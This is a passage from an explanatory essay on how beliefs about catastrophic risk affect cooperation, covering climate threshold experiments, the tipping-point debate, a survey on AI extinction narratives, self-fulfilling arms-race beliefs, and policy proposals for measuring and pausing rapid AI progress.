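What people believe about a danger can affect how large it becomes, because a government that expects its rivals to keep racing has little reason to stop. Beliefs also affect how much people will pay to avoid it, and economists have tested this with real money.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, describe a game that 400 students played in groups of ten at the University of Magdeburg. Each student could give up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Each chip given paid all ten members €0.05 apiece. If the group gave too few chips, each member lost €15. The instructions didn't mention climate change, but the cheap chips stood for ordinary cuts in emissions and the expensive ones for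 removing carbon dioxide from the air. Before deciding, each student proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge.

When the students knew that they needed 150 chips, eight of the ten groups gave enough. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference, and all ten groups succeeded when it could be anything from €10 to €20. But in another version, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200 and was chosen by spinning a wheel after the students had contributed. All ten of those groups failed. They gave 77 chips on average, fewer than the 100 they could have supplied from the cheap chips alone.

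Suppose a group of ten students needs exactly 150 chips and nine of them give 135 between them. The tenth can complete the total for €6, but if she holds back one €1 chip, she loses €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to her. With the €0.05 payment, a €1 chip brings her €0.20 and the whole group €2. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which all ten would be better off if everyone bought the expensive chips, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

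*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) added narrower ranges to find where cooperation breaks down.

| Chips needed | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Average given by a group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
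| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapses once the range is about 16 chips wide, because an expensive chip is then worth less to its buyer than it costs. With the range of 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had a 30 to 80 percent chance of avoiding it.

Scientists might narrow the range as a threshold approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in Australia, who played a game in groups of six over ten rounds. At first most groups knew only that they needed to give somewhere between $0 and $240 to avoid a loss. Halfway through, some learned that the figure was between $108 and $132, and they then gave about as much as groups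 that had known it from the start. Their average probability of avoiding the loss was 61 percent, compared with 42 percent for groups without a warning. With only ten groups of each kind, that difference could be due to chance. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, did not help.

Unlike the students, governments are not equally rich, they negotiate for decades, and nobody can tell them the exact odds. Communication may help them more than these results suggest. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, groups with rich and poor members did much better when they could make pledges, because the rich could promise to make up for what the poor could not afford. But that game had a known threshold, while real climate thresholds are very uncertain. For Greenland's ice sheet alone, the range is 0.8 to 3°C of warming.

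The threat of sudden catastrophe is therefore a weak reason for governments to cooperate when scientists cannot say where the threshold lies. It may still help, since Hurlstone and colleagues report an earlier finding that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties like those that made the Montreal Protocol work. In the game with a threshold between 100 and 200, a student who skips the expensive chips while everyone else buys them saves €10 and gives up €2. A fine of more than €8 would make buying the chips worthwhile, even if the threshold remained just as uncertain. They also suggest common technical standards, which helped limit oil pollution from tankers. Some standards become more useful to each country as more countries adopt them, which makes free-riding less attractive.

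### The dispute over "tipping points"

Some climate researchers think scientists should talk about tipping points much less. In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that the phrase covers processes with little in common. Most people expect a tipping point to be both sudden and self-sustaining. The loss of an ice sheet sustains itself but takes centuries, and Arctic summer sea ice, an early example of a tipping point, seems to shrink in proportion to the warming and could recover. Other writers apply the phrase to electric cars and food waste. There may not even be a fixed threshold, since in some climate models the Atlantic circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions.

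Kopp and colleagues also doubt that alarm leads to action. Politicians usually respond to a crisis that voters can see, such as a flood, but people may not recognise a tipping point when they pass one. Many people, including some climate negotiators, confuse tipping points with the temperature targets governments have agreed. Someone who thinks catastrophe begins at exactly 1.5°C may give up when the world passes that level, or stop trusting scientists when nothing dramatic happens. They may also support risky emergency measures, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight.

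Researchers have very little direct evidence about how the phrase "tipping point" affects people, and Kopp and colleagues present several of their claims as hypotheses to test. In one experiment they cite, some people read predictions of steady climate change and others read predictions that included tipping points. The two groups did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. This result fits poorly with both the hope that tipping points will motivate the public and the criticism that they cause despair.

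The scientists who adopted the phrase "tipping point" wanted to connect climate research to policy. James Hansen used it in a 2005 lecture to warn that feedbacks could abruptly speed up warming. In 2007, Tim Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber argued that governments could rule out any climate policy that clearly failed to avert the risk of reaching a tipping point. Lenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that scientists had firmly established few tipping points, but said that governments increasingly wanted a scientific basis for binding temperature targets. According to Grist, Kopp thinks the emphasis on tipping points may have made sense as a call to action 20 years ago, when the damage was less obvious.

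Scientists need some way to describe abrupt or irreversible change, because people can't tell from an average temperature that they could lose an ice sheet permanently. But scientists can say separately how fast a change would be, whether it would reinforce itself and whether anyone could reverse it, without using one phrase for all three. The case for cutting emissions doesn't depend on the wording, because every fraction of a degree of warming does some harm.

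### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

A similar complaint about AI is that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. Gilardi concludes in a University of Zurich statement that public debate need not choose between immediate and catastrophic risks.

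The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint about distraction. But survey respondents can easily say that both problems are serious, while a parliament with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says that people should generally assume such complaints are false. That may be right about public opinion, but a survey cannot show how politicians will use their time.

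### Believing in an unstoppable race

The sociologists William and Dorothy Thomas argued in 1928 that a mistaken belief can have real consequences because people act on it. In 1948 Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Jedlička applies the idea to AI, where a belief that nobody can stop a race could help start one.

In the race game with trade penalties, a country expects to do better by stopping only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to stop. Suppose two governments each put that chance at 80 percent, so both plan to stop. Advisers then convince one of them that the race is unstoppable, and its estimate falls to 60 percent. It starts to race, the other notices and joins in, and the advisers appear to have been right. Without the trade penalties, each country would have raced whatever it believed,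 so the advice would have made no difference. Believing that the race is unstoppable therefore does the most harm when an agreement was possible.

Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few. The United States built a very large force anyway. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of that build-up, admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so many weapons if it had had better information, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. The two countries were already rivals, but a false belief about the arms race made it bigger.

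Beliefs can also prevent what they predict, as in Jedlička's "social singularity". The human-choice account has the opposite weakness, because if everyone is confident that somebody will step in once the danger is clear, nobody may pay for the inspectors and emergency plans needed to do so.

### Measuring early and preparing the brakes

People who accept the Feedback account want to act before the growth becomes obvious. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their measures now and activate them as evidence arrives.

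The first step is measurement, because companies use their best AI systems internally before anyone else sees them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require leading companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their software is improving, and what goes wrong when they use AI internally. Companies would also report how they divide spending between researchers, experiments and running AI systems, which would help economists estimate the returns to research effort. Existing reporting laws either don't cover internal use well enough or don't specify what to measure. Outside evaluators could also test systems or work inside the companies, as Amodei proposes.

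A government could then set conditions for further progress, such as better monitoring of automated research or a limit on how much more capable AI may become within a given period, which would slow the cycle. Chan and colleagues also want officials to arrange in advance with data centres how to pause particular research. They want the riskiest tests to be run on isolated networks. Governments could use war games and emergency plans to prepare for such decisions.

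These measures can save a lot of time. Suppose a government takes 6 weeks to detect a dangerous acceleration, 26 weeks to agree on a rule and 7 weeks to enforce it, 39 weeks in total. If the danger doubles every d weeks, it will grow by a factor of 2^(39/d) before the rule takes effect.

If the government has already agreed on the rule, the delay falls to 13 weeks. Regular reports and a tested way to pause the work might reduce it to 4 weeks, with 2 to detect the problem, 1 to confirm it and 1 to act.

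| Doubling time | 39 weeks, unprepared | 13 weeks, rule ready | 4 weeks, rule, reports and pause ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 4 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 8 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 weeks | 740,000 times | 90 times | 4 times |

The first two rows use the current doubling times for the efficiency of AI training and the length of tasks AI can complete. The last row shows roughly what would happen if the slower of these trends became ten times as fast. Preparation is useful at today's pace and essential at the faster one. Slowing the cycle would also help, since raising the doubling time from 2 weeks to 4 would make the danger grow about 860-fold in 39 weeks rather than 740,000-fold.

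Danger may not grow as fast as efficiency, and efficiency might reach some natural limit before it doubles 20 times. A brake can also respond to a false alarm or miss a real danger. Current estimates of software progress differ so widely that a rule based on them alone would be very unreliable.

A clear trigger would still have an advantage seen in the threshold experiments, because everyone would know where the line was. Nobody knows at what point AI progress would run away, but governments could agree that companies must pause for an outside review once AI does half of their research. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups were modestly more likely to reach a final target if they also had to reach one halfway. The danger would not actually start at the line, so governments would need penalties to make companies respect it. They would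 also have to explain that the line was a policy choice, or it could cause the same confusion as the 1.5°C target.

### Changing incentives and building resilience

The Human-choice account leads people to ask who gains from a risk and who bears the harm. Liability law can shift some of that burden by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a company could spend €2 million on a test that would remove a 1 percent chance of doing €500 million of damage. If it had to pay for all the damage, the test would reduce its expected losses by €5 million and be worth the money. But a company worth only €100 million cannot lose more than that, so the test would reduce its expected losses by just €1 million, and it would do better financially to skip it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the damage a company might do and the amount it can pay, but liability can do little about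 a disaster that would bankrupt every insurer or leave nobody to sue.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They recommend incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against attacks, including attacks that don't involve AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

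Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how much influence people still have. They suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue to support people and pay for human participation in important work. Kasirzadeh argues that regulators also need to study how separate harms make one another worse. An agency that examined only fake news, or only cyberattacks, could miss how such harms combine in her 2040 scenario.

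These proposals need governments that are willing and able to enforce them. A country that taxes automation heavily may lose business to one that doesn't, so it faces much the same problem as a country that stops racing while others continue. The proposals also take time to work, so a tax that is effective over ten years will be of little use in a crisis that lasts only weeks.

### If the other account is true

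Someone who acts on the wrong account can do harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany quickly closed several nuclear reactors and burned more coal than it would have if they had kept running. The closures removed a small risk of a sudden disaster at those plants, but coal smoke kills people every year. Slowing AI could similarly delay new medicines. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse its power to slow AI by restraining every company except one it favours.

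The opposite mistake is to rely on ordinary regulation when the danger is fast and irreversible. The table gives an illustrative cost for each policy, which includes the cost of the policy itself and of any harm it fails to prevent.

| | The danger is sudden | The danger is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Brake early** | 20 | 30 |
| **Correct problems as they appear** | 100 | 10 |

Braking early saves 80 if the danger is sudden and wastes 20 if it is gradual, so on average it is the better policy if the chance of a sudden danger is above 20 percent. If failing to prevent a sudden disaster led to a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, a chance of about 2 percent would be enough.

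This is a serious argument for caution, but it's easy to misuse. Someone could justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster, however unlikely. The calculation also depends on the brake working. If the brake had only an even chance of working, the average loss from braking early against a sudden danger would be 60, and the 20 percent threshold would rise to 33 percent. The number for gradual danger may be wrong too, because a brake that gives a few officials control over AI could speed up the loss of everyone else's influence.

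Governments can justify some measures without settling which account is right. Reliable reports of how companies use AI, incident reports and protections for whistleblowers would help detect an explosion and help regulators see where people were losing oversight. Better computer security and stocks of medical supplies would reduce the damage from a fast attack and from ordinary crime or disease. Schelling's case for weapons that can survive an attack also holds under both accounts, because such weapons give leaders time to check a warning and to negotiate.

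Other measures help with one danger and worsen the other. If anyone can download a powerful model, fewer people depend on a handful of companies, but nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous. Restricting the model to a few companies makes a pause easier to enforce but also gives those companies more power. Governments could reduce this conflict by restricting only the models that testing shows to be unusually dangerous.

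Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments use AI to make policy faster. In a sudden crisis, that could save crucial weeks, but officials who rely on AI may lose the ability to judge its advice. They could guard against this by regularly practising emergency decisions without AI, even if they would use it in a real emergency.
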